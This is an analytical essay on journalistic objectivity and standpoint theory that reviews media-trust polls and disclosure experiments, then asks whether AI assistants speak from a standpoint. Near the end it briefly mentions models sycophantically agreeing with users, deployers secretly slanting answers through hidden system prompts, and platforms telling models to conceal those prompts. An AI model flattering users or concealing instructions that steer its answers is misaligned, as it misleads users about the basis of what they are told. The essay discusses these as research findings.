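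Outside critics suspect that feminist philosophers will accept only the conclusions that suit them. Elizabeth Anderson answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that all research guided by values must leave open the possibility of discovering that those values rest on false beliefs. Wallace's kind of journalism could meet this condition. A reporter who supports transgender rights would have to be willing to publish evidence that a policy she favours isn't working.

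### Group membership

The theory can also seem to imply that a person's group determines what they can know. An editor who read it that way might send the paper's only Black reporter to every story about police violence, assuming she must know best.

Harding rejects this. She points out that Hegel wasn't a slave but still saw that the slave's activities were the better place to start in understanding slaves and masters. She also argues that men can produce feminist knowledge and have a duty to. Theorists in this tradition use "standpoint" more narrowly than most people do, to mean something a group achieves through reflection and political struggle rather than the perspective everybody has just by living a particular life. Haraway writes that there is "no single feminist standpoint" and warns against romanticising the views of the powerless. Hester (2024), in *Against Immediacy*, takes her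 to mean that no situation automatically gives anyone a superior understanding.

It is unclear who decides whether somebody has achieved a standpoint. If a woman reflects on her life and concludes that feminists are wrong about it, they could reply that she hasn't achieved one yet, and then no woman's disagreement could count against them. Harding's best defence against this objection is her view that marginalised lives supply questions rather than answers. On that view, a cleaner who opposes free buses gives the newsroom as good a reason to look at the timetable as one who wants them.

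Hiring people from different backgrounds should help, but only if their editors listen. A newspaper gains nothing by hiring a former night cleaner if it then cuts her question about the last bus. Bueter (2024), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, argues that scientific communities need a diversity of social positions and values, as well as institutions that stop members from unfairly discounting what some people say.

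### Disclosures come from a position too

Suppose the bus reporter adds a note to her story saying that she takes the bus to work and would like it to be free. The note is true, but she chose what went into it. She left out that her brother drives a taxi, because it hadn't occurred to her that free buses might take passengers from him. If she added a second note explaining how she wrote the first, or a third explaining the second, she would write it with the same blind spots.

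The geographer Gillian Rose (1997) describes running into this problem in *Situating knowledges*. She was interviewing a working-class Scottish man in an arts centre café, with a tape recorder on the table, when he joked to a passing friend that he was being interviewed for Radio 4, a national BBC station. Rose couldn't tell whether he meant the recorder or her middle-class English accent. Later she wasn't even sure whether he had said "Radio 4" or "Radio Forth", a regional commercial station. Colleagues had advised her to work out her position and write it into her research, but she found that she couldn't do so even for this one joke. She argues that the advice assumes a researcher can see all of herself and her circumstances. A researcher who claimed to do that would be performing the god trick on herself.

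Rose is right about complete disclosure, and Haraway had already granted the point about self-knowledge: "We are not immediately present to ourselves." But an incomplete disclosure can still be useful if it helps somebody else find what the writer missed. A reader who learns that the reporter takes the bus can ask whether she talked to any drivers, and a colleague who knows her family can ask about the brother. Harding similarly thinks the most searching study of a scientific community has to start from the lives of people it has pushed to the margins. *The Promise of Feminist Reflexivities* (2020) also argues that developing Haraway's idea requires a shared research programme.

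Whether readers can challenge a disclosure therefore matters more than how long it is. Disclosure helps least with the assumptions that Harding worries about most, because a reporter won't think to declare what everyone around her takes for granted. A reporter who works office hours could list her politics, her commute and her brother's job, and readers who work the same hours still wouldn't ask how the cleaner gets home.

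## Whether readers trust a declared viewpoint more than a claimed absence of one

Rosen thought readers would find it easier to trust a journalist who tells them "here's where I'm coming from" than one who claims to have no view. In 2010 he proposed trying this by linking each reporter's byline to a disclosure page with a biography, a statement of outlook, and any political donations and memberships. Some newsrooms could keep the older style while others experimented with disclosure, but he expected trust in the press to keep falling if nothing changed.

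### The forecast of falling trust

Gallup regularly asks Americans how much they trust the mass media to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. In September 2010, two months before Rosen explained the view from nowhere on his blog, 43 percent had a great deal or a fair amount of trust. *Distrust in U.S. Media Edges Up to Record High* (Morales, 2010) reports that this tied the record low. By 2025 the figure had dropped to 28 percent. It recovered to about a third in September 2026, mainly because trust rose among Republicans, according to *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026).

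Rosen was therefore right that trust fell for most of the period, but the polls give much weaker support to his explanation. Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* puts trust at 68 to 72 percent in the 1970s, when newsroom objectivity had been the norm for about half a century. If claiming to have no view destroys trust, the effect took decades to appear. Rosen could reply that readers in the 1970s had fewer ways to discover what a report left out.

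His explanation fits the party figures less well. In 2025, 8 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats trusted the media, according to Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025). *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) put the figures at 22 and 50 percent a year later. Reporters can hardly have changed how they present themselves enough in that time to explain why Republicans' trust nearly tripled. What politicians say about the press probably matters too. *New study shows local news is vulnerable to partisan attacks* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which attacks by Republican politicians lowered trust in local newspapers, most of all among Republican voters but also among Democrats and independents.

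Gallup's question also groups Fox News with the *New York Times*, so the answers can't show which style of journalism people trust. Experiments are better suited to measuring that.

### Whether unresolved disputes leave readers helpless

Critics of "he said, she said" reporting had long assumed that it harms readers. Raymond Pingree, a communication researcher then at Ohio State University, tested whether reading two conflicting claims without being told which is right makes people feel that they can't find out what is true.

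Ohio State University's *Passive News Reports May Lead Readers To Feel They Can't Find The* (2011) describes an experiment in which 538 college students each read one of four versions of an invented news story about an invented health care bill. Opponents in the story said the bill would cost far more than the estimated $200 million and would duplicate Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Two versions left both disputes unresolved, and the other two added facts that showed which side was right. The students then rated statements such as "If I wanted to, I could figure out the facts behind most political disputes."

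Among students interested in health care, those who had read an unresolved version of a story about one bill felt less able to find the truth in politics in general. The questions measured their confidence rather than their skill. The students also answered right after reading, so the effect may not have lasted.

*Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs, news evaluations, information seeking* (Pingree, Brossard and McLeod, 2014) tested whether readers like it when a reporter settles a dispute. According to the American Press Institute, a research and training organisation for newspapers, all 436 participants, again undergraduates, read about a protest over labour and environmental issues at a corporation. Half of them read a version with three extra paragraphs in which the reporter assessed the competing claims and found each side partly right.

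On scales from 0 to 10, students rated the longer article higher than the shorter one for being unbiased and credible (5.64 against 5.23) and for satisfying the need for information (4.45 against 3.80). They also said they were a little more likely to read another story on related issues (5.97 against 5.56). These gains are small, but a reporter who avoids verdicts for fear of seeming biased would have expected losses. Students who read the extra paragraphs also came away with more accurate beliefs about the dispute, whatever their politics.

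The extra paragraphs, however, left students who weren't interested in the issues less confident that they could find the truth in politics. Perhaps people who don't follow a dispute assume that somebody could easily settle it, until a reporter shows them how complicated it is. Resolving a dispute can therefore make uninterested readers less confident, even though interested readers can lose confidence when it is left unresolved. An uninterested reader who learns something from the verdict may still be better off, despite being slightly less confident.

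### When the verdict favours one side

Students on both sides of the protest could find something to like in Pingree's article because the reporter confirmed some of each side's claims. In the bus example, the auditor's figure is much closer to the supporters' estimate, so the plan's opponents may respond less favorably.

In two studies reported in *Readers trust journalists less when they debunk rather than confirm claims*, Stein and Meyersohn (2024) found that people generally trusted journalists who confirmed that a claim was true, but were more distrustful of journalists who corrected a false one. One explanation they draw on is that people expect one another not to be negative. If that is right, even a well-supported correction can reduce readers' trust, which suggests that Paul Taylor, who confessed to seeking refuge in the middle, was responding to a real danger.

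A correction may do less damage to trust when other material accompanies it. The Journalist's Resource describes a later five-day experiment by Pingree and others with 1,187 American adults. The researchers varied whether the news on offer included fact-checks and whether it included opinion pieces defending journalism. The paper, which Brewminate reprints, reports that fact-checks raised trust in the media and readers' confidence that they could find the truth only when the opinion pieces were there too. Journalists in this experiment gained trust partly by arguing openly for something, but they were defending their own profession, which is very different from disclosing whom they vote for.

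### Explaining how a story came about

"Transparency" can mean explaining how a reporter worked or saying what the reporter believes. Rosen's proposal is mainly about beliefs, but many of the experiments are about methods. *Bolstering trust by 'letting them know who we are'* (Toff, Velloso and Ofori, 2025) summarises the terms of one standard scheme, by the media scholar Michael Karlsson. His "disclosure transparency" consists of publishing the material behind a story and clarifying editorial standards, which a newspaper could do without mentioning anyone's politics.

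Experiments on transparency have had mixed and often disappointing results. *Readers value objectivity over transparency*, by Tandoc and Thomas, reports an online experiment in which 222 people rated articles without transparency features as more credible than articles with them. *The more, the better?* reports two much larger experiments, with 2,262 participants in all, one using an article presented as coming from a local newspaper and the other from a national one. Transparency tools made no difference to how credible people found the article or its source. Readers' involvement in the topic and their scepticism of the media mattered more.

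One reason may be that readers don't notice transparency features. Koliska (2022), in *Trust and Journalistic Transparency Online*, also found in a first experiment that these features may not increase trust, and ran a second to find out why. In the second, people valued transparency but had trouble recognising and recalling it.

The Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas got a more encouraging result when it added a box to a news story explaining how the journalist had approached the story. The box raised trust in the news organisation, according to Nieman Lab's *Want to build trust with readers?* (2019). But Nieman Lab also reports that only 33.7 percent of readers remembered a similar box, headed "Behind Our Reporting", when it was in the middle of the story, and 21.2 percent when it was at the bottom, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Rosen's disclosure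 page would do worse still, since readers have to click on a byline to see it.

The content of a disclosure must also matter. A box can make a reporter look diligent, but some disclosures contain unwelcome news. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people political and lifestyle articles with a detailed note about the use of AI in writing them, a one-line note, or no note. They concluded that not every such note lowers trust, but that readers' wish for more transparency can conflict with their trust in the article. The sample is too small to settle much. Still, saying that a reporter interviewed twelve bus drivers probably affects trust differently from saying that software drafted the article.

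### Introducing the reporter

Personal details seem to make readers feel closer to a reporter without improving their opinion of the newspaper. In an experiment described in Nieman Lab's *Readers don't care that you were editor of your college newspaper* (2020), 634 people read a biography of Jim Phelps, an invented science reporter at the invented *Gazette Star*. A personal photo and personal details made participants feel they knew Phelps better but didn't change their attitude to the news organisation.

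In 2023 the *New York Times* began publishing "enhanced bios", which look a lot like Rosen's disclosure page. Readers reach the bios by clicking on a byline, and the headings include "My Background" and "Journalistic Ethics". The *Times* said research had shown that readers who know more about its reporters are more likely to trust their reporting, but it did not cite any.

Toff and colleagues collected 1,160 of these biographies and analysed a random sample of 350. Nearly two-thirds named a university degree, and about a third mentioned awards. Only 6 percent referred to marriage or children, 2 percent to race or ethnicity, and none to religion. A typical page reads more like a CV than a statement of outlook. A few came closer to what Rosen had in mind. The critic Wesley Morris wrote that race wasn't the only window through which he viewed the world, but that as an African American he considered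 it "an illuminating lens".

The credentials may reveal more than the reporters intended. Of the biographies that named a degree, nearly three in ten mentioned an Ivy League or similarly elite university. Of those that placed a reporter somewhere in the United States, more than half mentioned the New York, Washington or Los Angeles area, and fewer than 1 percent mentioned a rural community. Toff and colleagues suspect that readers on the right will see such backgrounds as signs of liberal politics, but they didn't test this or whether the pages raise trust. If they are right, the *Times* has given some readers an impression of its reporters' viewpoints without giving the reporters a chance to explain them.

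### Revealing the newsroom's politics

Tandoc and Thomas also found that people rated objective articles as more credible and more newsworthy than opinionated ones. This counts against putting opinions into news reports, but not directly against Rosen's disclosure page. The bus reporter could write a story without opinion and mention on a separate page that she wants the buses to be free.

*In Diversity We Trust?* (DuBosar, Hmielowski and Rasul, 2025) came closer to testing the proposal. It reports three online experiments in which people saw a short description of a news outlet and, in most cases, a graphic showing the politics of its journalists. In the first, some participants learned that a real programme, *The National Desk*, had equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and others that one group had a large majority. A control group learned nothing about the journalists' politics.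 The second experiment used party affiliation instead of ideology, and the third repeated the second with a fictional outlet, in case the programme's name had affected the answers.

The results were similar each time. When one party or ideology dominated the newsroom, people trusted the outlet less, were less willing to use it, and were more inclined to avoid it. Republicans and Democrats both distrusted newsrooms full of people from the opposing party or ideology, but neither group trusted a newsroom of its own side more than a balanced one. The balanced newsroom did no better than one whose politics participants were told nothing about.

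This counts against the idea that disclosure will restore trust across a divided country. A newsroom that reveals a clear majority loses trust on one side and gains none on the other. Revealing an even split doesn't gain trust either, and a newsroom may not have one to reveal.

Rosen could still reply to the experiments in several ways. Participants learned how many journalists leaned each way, but not what any of them thought or why, and they read no articles. Their reactions might also change with the topic of the news, as Petrova (2025) notes in *A newsroom's political makeup affects public trust, study finds*. The experiments also could not test the benefit of disclosure in Shapiro's model, because that benefit depends on what a journalist with known politics reports.

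The larger problem is that the control group saw an outlet that said nothing about its journalists' politics, not one that claimed its journalists have no views. People may not mind the silence but still resent the claim. This evidence suggests that saying nothing works better than revealing a one-sided newsroom, but it doesn't show whether Rosen is right that declaring a view works better than denying one.

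### What people say they want

In surveys, most Americans favor something closer to reticence than to the disclosure Rosen proposes. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Journalists in the Digital Age* is based on an April 2025 survey of 9,397 adults, with a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points. Only 13 percent said it was always or usually acceptable for journalists to express political views while reporting, and 56 percent said it was rarely or never acceptable. Yet 56 percent also thought journalists are often unable to keep their views out of their reporting, a belief held by 74 percent of Republicans and 39 percent of Democrats.

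Many people thus want reporters to withhold their opinions but doubt that those opinions stay out of the news. This supports James Poniewozik's remark that few believe in the "sham of neutrality".

Age makes some difference. About a third of people under 30 thought it generally acceptable for journalists to share political views on social media, roughly double the proportion among those 65 and over. Preferences also vary outside the United States. *Why some people don't actually want impartial news* examines data on audience attitudes from 40 countries.

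People also care more about how reporters work than about their politics. In the Pew survey, 66 percent thought it very or extremely important for journalists to share how they handle mistakes, 49 percent how they find and choose the people in their stories, and 26 percent whether they support a party or cause. An earlier survey that Toff and colleagues cite found that about two in five Americans considered reporters' "political leanings" very or extremely important to know. The wording may explain some of the gap between the surveys, since a reporter can have leanings without supporting a party.

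Journalists and the public disagree most clearly about whether every side of an issue deserves equal coverage. In 2022 Pew Research Center surveyed 11,889 American journalists and 9,388 adults. *U.S. journalists differ from the public in their views of 'bothsidesism'* reports that 55 percent of the journalists said the sides do not always deserve equal coverage, compared with 22 percent of the public. Among journalists whose outlet's audience leaned left, the share was 69 percent. Among members of the public with little or no trust in the news, 84 percent wanted journalists always to strive for equal coverage, compared with 66 percent of those with a great deal or a fair amount of trust. A newsroom that stops striving for equal coverage therefore risks annoying the people it most needs to win back.

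Most respondents to the 2025 survey wanted equal coverage, but not "he said, she said" reporting. Three-quarters again said all sides always deserve equal coverage, and 82 percent said journalists should report a public figure's false statement and make clear that it is false. Only 7 percent wanted it reported without the correction. These answers are consistent if "coverage" means a hearing, since a reporter can quote a claim and still correct it.

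But surveys measure what people say they want, and people may react differently to an actual report, so an editor who follows the surveys could still lose readers' trust. Most people say they want corrections, yet Stein and Meyersohn found that corrections make them more distrustful of the journalist. One man in a Pew focus group said that a journalist who admits too many mistakes gets a reputation for "misinformation and fake news". People also say they value transparency, but Koliska's participants struggled to notice it.

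### What would settle the matter

A better experiment would compare the claim that Rosen attacks with the alternatives to it. Researchers could show people the same reports about free buses and vary only a note beside the reporter's name:

- The reporter has no view on free buses.
- The reporter has a view, and the paper asks her to keep it out of her reports.
- The reporter would like the buses to be free.
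- No note at all.

The researchers could also show half of each group how she checked the figures, to separate the effect of disclosing a method from the effect of disclosing an opinion. They would have to confirm that people had read the notes, or they might wrongly conclude that readers who missed the notes didn't care about them.

The reports would also need to vary, with some helping the plan she supports, some hurting it, and some containing errors. A real newspaper can't print errors on purpose, so that part would need volunteers and an invented paper. The rest could run in a real newspaper for several months, long enough to see who stops reading.

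Average trust would be a poor measure of how disclosure affects readers. Suppose people who don't know a reporter's view give all her reports 6 out of 10 for trust. People who know she wants free buses might give 4 to a report that favors the plan and 8 to one that counts against it. The average is still 6, so a study that measured only the average would find no effect, even though disclosure had changed how people judged every report. Readers would be right to adjust this way if she really is less careful when the news suits her, but if she is equally careful either way, they would judge her reports less accurately than people who don't know her view.

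So the researchers should also ask people what they think free buses would cost. If those who knew the journalist's view gave more accurate estimates than those who read that she had none, Rosen would have a strong case, even if they trusted her no more. If their estimates were no better and the plan's opponents stopped reading her, as Margaret Sullivan feared, the case for withholding her view would be stronger.

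None of this would test Sulzberger's worry that announcing a view makes a reporter cling to it. To test that, a newspaper would have to choose at random which reporters declare their views and then compare how often reporters in each group publish facts that hurt their own side, which few editors are likely to agree to.

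## Whether an AI assistant speaks from a standpoint

The notes in that experiment rest on the assumption that the bus reporter either has a view on free buses or doesn't, and that her editor can find out by asking. It isn't obvious that an AI assistant has a view to find, and asking it settles very little because people trained it to give whatever answer it gives.

Rosen's first charge, moved from newsrooms to assistants, comes to three claims:

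- The assistant's answers reflect a standpoint.
- The assistant or its maker denies this.
- The denial hides choices that users would want to know about.

The charge holds only if all three conditions are met. It would not apply to an assistant whose maker published every relevant choice, even if the answers were heavily slanted. It would also not apply to an assistant whose answers reflected no standpoint, because "I have no view" would be true.

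### What the makers ask for

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists objectivity as a default that a user can override only with an explicit instruction. A user can therefore ask for a speech in favour of free buses, but merely sounding keen on them shouldn't make the answer more favourable. An earlier announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the rules also forbade companies building on OpenAI's models from presenting an assistant as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda.

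OpenAI pledges, in the "red-line principles" of its Model Spec, never to use system prompts to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. In October 2026, the company announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Spec around five values. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line and reported in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that they were similar in philosophy and practice, with no change to the red-line principles.

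Most of these rules concern conduct. A model can follow them without claiming to have or lack views, just as the bus reporter can follow Bill Keller's version of the newsroom norm while wanting the buses to be free. OpenAI acknowledges that the rules themselves reflect a standpoint. It writes that what counts as "helpful and safe" is the product of "inherently value-laden decision-making", and that intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs to make. In one of its examples, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and it counts an answer that opens with ethical questions about the business as a violation. Many people would agree with that, though many doctors would not. OpenAI has taken a public position on how much moral comment a customer should hear.

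Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published a constitution describing the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the text plays a crucial part in training and "directly shapes Claude's behavior", though Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. A company that publishes the values it tries to give a model can hardly claim that the model answers from no position.

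If an assistant denies having a standpoint, it is more likely to do so in the conversation itself. When a user asks whether the city should make its buses free, it might reply "I have no opinions" or "I don't share opinions on this". The first reply may well be true, if having an opinion requires believing or wanting something. But a user could easily take it to mean that the rest of the answer is neutral, when that answer might spend four paragraphs on the cost and one sentence on the hospital cleaner who can't get home.

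A reporter who says "I don't share opinions on this" is being honest, because she has an opinion and is withholding it. An AI assistant that says the same thing can mislead users by implying that it has a settled view, which it may not have. Users also don't learn from the statement how the assistant arrived at its answer.

Even a refusal to answer may not be reticence. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the richness of the political concepts researchers found in different models with how well those models followed ideological instructions before they started refusing. It concludes that frequent refusals reflect "a capability deficit" rather than a principled stance. On this account, models with few relevant concepts refuse when an instruction is unfamiliar. They are like a reporter who doesn't discuss the bus plan because she has never thought about buses, rather than because her paper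 asks her not to.

### One question through five layers

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues argue in *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) that a model speaks from somewhere. They say that makers usually present their models as speaking from "nowhere", in roughly Rosen's sense, as even-handed instruments with no position of their own apart from some bias that engineers can reduce. That description is a little unfair to the documents OpenAI and Anthropic have published, but the paper's argument about the word "bias" is more interesting.

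Bias is a departure from a standard, but people who use the word often don't say which standard they mean. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a review of 189 papers on bias in AI, 82 percent of which gave no working definition of bias. They prefer to discuss positionality, the position from which someone or something speaks, described so that others can locate and contest it. They take the idea from Haraway and Harding, among others.

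"Bias" and "standpoint" both seem useful words. If an assistant tells a user that free buses will cost $60 million, the claim can be checked against the auditor's estimate of $30 million and called "biased" or just "wrong". But no auditor can say whether the assistant should put the taxpayer's bill before the cleaner's journey home, so it is more useful to ask who made the choices that produced that order. Murray-Rust and colleagues sort such choices into layers, and answering whether the city should make its buses free involves choices at every layer.

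A model starts with its training corpus, and somebody decides which websites to collect, in which languages, and what to throw away. Transport consultants and newspaper columnists have written far more about bus fares than night cleaners have. Filtering can make this imbalance worse. The filter meant to remove harmful content from C4, a widely used collection of web text, also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text.

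In fine-tuning, the maker decides what a good answer looks like and whom to hire to rate the model's attempts. The model will learn to give the kind of answer the raters prefer, whether that is a recommendation or a list of advantages and drawbacks followed by the conclusion that it depends on the city's priorities.

Whoever deploys an assistant controls its system prompt. Suppose the city's transport department puts an assistant on its website and instructs it to speak warmly of the current service and avoid discussing fares. A resident who asks about free buses will then get an answer that a department manager partly wrote. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite research finding that companies generally don't publish system prompts and that most platforms instruct models to conceal them. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI promised further transparency when it significantly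 adapts a model's behaviour, for example through system messages, but only to users of its own products, which wouldn't include the transport department's assistant.

The designers of the application around the model choose which documents it can search, so it may find an auditor's report or only a campaign leaflet. They also choose how the answer looks, and how confident the interface makes it seem affects how much people rely on it, whether or not it is accurate. A chat window usually shows one fluent reply that uses the word "I", whereas a newspaper can print two columnists on the same page who disagree with each other.

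The user makes the last choices that shape an answer. Someone who asks about free buses and mentions that she drives a taxi may hear about lost taxi fares. Someone who asks why free buses are a good idea will probably get reasons why they are, especially if the model tends toward sycophancy, agreeing with whatever the user seems to think.

At each layer, Murray-Rust and colleagues separate the people who make the choices, what they intend, and what results. The C4 filter shows why this distinction matters. Its builders intended to remove abuse, and a description of that intention wouldn't have revealed the missing dialect. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with it. Murray-Rust and colleagues find published statements of intention at every layer of the model and its applications,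 most of them promising neutrality. Statements about the people involved tend to cover those with less power, such as raters and users, and hardly any company that deploys an assistant describes the combined result of all the layers.

The fact that people make choices at every layer doesn't prove that an answer leans. A fire report involves choices at every stage too, and readers seldom mind. Choices at different layers can also offset each other. A corpus full of columnists complaining about the cost of buses, followed by raters who love public transport, might produce an answer that doesn't lean much either way. Many people shape an assistant's answers, but the only way to tell whether the answers lean is to examine them. Some individual choices are still worth knowing about regardless of their combined effect, including the transport department's instruction.

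Murray-Rust and colleagues consider two objections. The first is an ethical objection that they have taken a concept marginalised people developed for themselves and applied it to corporate machinery. They reply that feminist critics used the concept to explain why people gave women, and Black women in particular, too little credit, and that they themselves are using it to explain why people give these models too much. The second objection is that a model isn't a person and nobody can hold it to account for what it asserts. They accept this, and argue only that users treat the text as if somebody were speaking. That seems enough, because the bus example depends only on a resident taking the model's answer seriously, whether or not the model has a mind.

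### The view from everywhere

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) is more hopeful about AI impartiality. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to imagine choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what class, race, talents or religion they would have. Critics doubt that anyone can do this, since a rich person behind the veil still has a lifetime's experience of being rich. A language model has no class or childhood to set aside, and it has learned from text by and about people of every kind. It might therefore approach impartiality by accumulating identities instead of subtracting them as Rawls proposed, which would give it a "view from everywhere".

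Neuman contrasts this with the view from nowhere in Nagel's sense. The two are closer than their names suggest, since Nagel also wanted an understanding of minds that takes in many points of view, but his method requires stepping back from each of them. A model that can write what Ben and Ana would each say about the cold office has useful material for this, but it may not have stepped back from either view.

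Neuman describes four ways a model could come to sound impartial. If it recommends free buses for people on low incomes, it may have worked out what would be fair to people whoever they turned out to be. It may have averaged the opinions in its corpus. It may have repeated the outlook of the educated professionals who write much of what is online. Or it may have used the language of fairness and inclusion because raters rewarded it. All four could produce exactly the same sentence.

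The paper's abstract refers to data on how people, base models (which have not yet been fine-tuned) and finished models judge classic moral dilemmas, but the draft contains no results, only a design for tests that could tell the four explanations apart. Researchers would give a model the same dilemma with no assigned identity, then as a particular kind of person, such as an employer or a worker, then from behind the veil. They would also use invented peoples called the Orins, Belans and Taves, each with a stated income, state of health and level of opportunity. If replacing the invented names with those of familiar groups changed the model's decision while the circumstances stayed the same, the model would be reacting to the names. Another test would make a historically dominant group the poorest, to see whether the model still favoured the group that usually gets sympathy. Comparing base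 models with finished ones would show which stage of training a pattern came from.

The view from everywhere is a hypothesis until somebody runs these tests, and the existing evidence doesn't favour it much. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) questioned a wide range of models using the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory of the basic concerns behind moral judgment. The models differed from one another and from a nationally representative sample of people, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. Neuman could say that a view from everywhere needn't match the average opinion of one country. It is harder to explain why models that each had a view from everywhere would disagree, and why more capable models would disagree more.

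Neuman also concedes much of what Murray-Rust and colleagues say. Affluent and literate people produce more text, companies select it, and raters shape what the model does with it. Adding the missing voices doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to decide whether to weight them by population, vulnerability or expertise, and Neuman thinks there is no neutral answer. A government that asked a model what night cleaners think, instead of asking the cleaners, would be guilty of "technocratic ventriloquism". The disagreement between the two papers is therefore more about what to hope for from models than about how they are made.

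Neuman's warning about bland consensus may be the most useful part of the paper. Fine-tuning can give a model a restrained, institutional manner, so that it acknowledges every perspective, avoids offence and recommends compromise. This sounds wise, but it can hide that people hold incompatible views. If 45 out of every 100 residents want free buses, 45 want to keep the $2 fare and spend the money on new routes, and 10 want a $1 fare, an assistant that suggests $1 as a sensible compromise is presenting the view of a tenth of residents as if everyone shared it.

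This resembles Rosen's phony mean but is harder to detect. The $1 fare isn't a factual error, so no auditor can correct it, and residents may never learn that there were two large camps. If a model does represent many standpoints, it could describe both camps and their reasons, as Neuman wants.

### Whether there is a stable standpoint to disclose

A third possibility is that an assistant has no standpoint of its own, because its politics change with its instructions. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a finding that contextual framing explains about 90 percent of the variance in models' answers to political-compass questions, which place people on political scales. The framing in that research was much more forceful than a change in tone or layout, though readers might not realize this because Murray-Rust and colleagues mention the finding alongside the effects of an application's interface.

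Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, asked seven models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, to rate 70 political statements on a five-label scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The models answered once with no political instructions and then as each of 12 personas that the researchers wrote into the system prompt. The personas ranged from moderate to extreme in four directions: economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian. Each persona text was 70 to 250 words long, addressed the model as "you" and told it what it believed. The most authoritarian one treated order as sacred and human nature as dangerous and sinful. The researchers ran the whole procedure ten times, which produced 63,700 answers.

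The persona given to a model accounted for 88 percent of the variance on the economic scale and 93 percent on the scale from progress to tradition, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3 percent on either.

Bućan and colleagues say that the high figure for framing is partly a result of their design. The share of variance that personas explain depends on how extreme the researchers make them, as a small example shows. Two assistants that always differ by 4 points on a 100-point scale might score 90 and 86 with a revolutionary persona, and 10 and 6 with a hardline free-market persona. The persona then explains 99.75 percent of the variance. With two mild personas, the assistants might score 52 and 48 with one and 48 and 44 with the other. The persona's share then falls to 50 percent, although the assistants still differ by 4 points.

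The result also depends on what researchers vary. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) placed 26 models on political scales. According to Bućan and colleagues, that audit kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire, and the model's identity explained more than 90 percent of the variance. This doesn't contradict the study that attributes 90 percent to the instructions, because models keep fairly distinct positions when researchers rephrase the questions but leave those positions when told to adopt another persona.

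The models' response to personas is still a real finding. All of them played the authoritarian when asked, and their answers shifted noticeably. With no persona, the models chose the neutral label 38 percent of the time on average, compared with less than 2 percent when playing the revolutionary leftist. An assistant that appears undecided about politics by default can take clear political positions once it is given a persona.

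But the same study also contains signs of a more stable standpoint. With no persona, six of the seven models fell in the left and progressive quarter of the compass. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers wrote personas that combined an economic position with a position on state power. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek and Gemini, stayed close to where they had been with no persona. The right-wing authoritarian persona also moved every model toward tradition, although its text took no position on tradition or progress. The models seem to have learned which opinions usually go together, though possible overlap between the questionnaire's scales may explain part of the shift.

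Other research is similarly mixed. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers could identify moral categories from a model's internal activity, which suggests that the model has organised moral concepts. The paper also reviews evidence of "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its moral reasons to the identity it attributes to the user.

There is therefore still something to disclose. A good speechwriter who can write for either party may still have political views, and a particular speech can certainly take a side. The resident who asks about free buses gets one answer from one assistant with one set of instructions, not answers from all 12 personas. That answer can lean whether or not the model would have leaned the other way for somebody else. A lean that changes easily is poorly described as the model's opinion, but it may still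 be a standpoint in the broader sense, one that belongs to the model as somebody has set it up.

Because instructions change a model's answers so easily, it is also more important to know who wrote them. Bućan and colleagues point out that platforms and developers control the system prompt much more directly than users do, so people may encounter "a political default they cannot see or contest". In some products, software builds the instructions from a user's past conversations, so nobody has chosen the default.

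The 90 percent figure shouldn't be generalized much beyond the study's conditions. It comes from forced choices between five labels, in English, over two days in May 2026, and Bućan and colleagues didn't test how positions drift during a conversation. A resident who asks about buses gets several paragraphs, which have room for hedging that a label doesn't.

### How far an assistant resembles a reporter

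Rosen's second charge depends on reporters having something to fear. Paul Taylor looked for refuge in the middle because he had a career and a reputation to protect. An AI assistant has no career, reputation, vote or family.

An AI assistant's maker does have interests, and some of them could favour the view from nowhere. One of OpenAI's three stated goals for the Model Spec is to maintain its "license to operate". A company that needs the goodwill of governments and customers of every party has a good reason to prefer answers that annoy nobody, whether or not they are the most accurate. That doesn't show that OpenAI acts on this incentive. It has promised to optimise answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue, and newspapers have owners and advertisers too. But fine-tuning could train a company's caution into a model that doesn't share the company's reasons for it.

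OpenAI's pledge not to compromise objectivity also covers only what it does intentionally, which leaves out the shared assumptions that worried Harding. If everyone who wrote and tested the instructions drives to work, the answer could leave out the cleaner without anyone intending it.

In most respects an assistant resembles a newspaper more than a reporter. The Model Spec serves partly as a style guide, and the system prompt partly as an editor. When the *New York Times* stopped using the word "torture" for waterboarding, no individual reporter's politics explained the change, so readers needed to know about the policy. Users of an assistant likewise need to know about rules on wording in its training or instructions, because one such rule could affect every conversation it has on the subject. A biography of the assistant in the style of Rosen's disclosure page would therefore leave out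 most of what matters.

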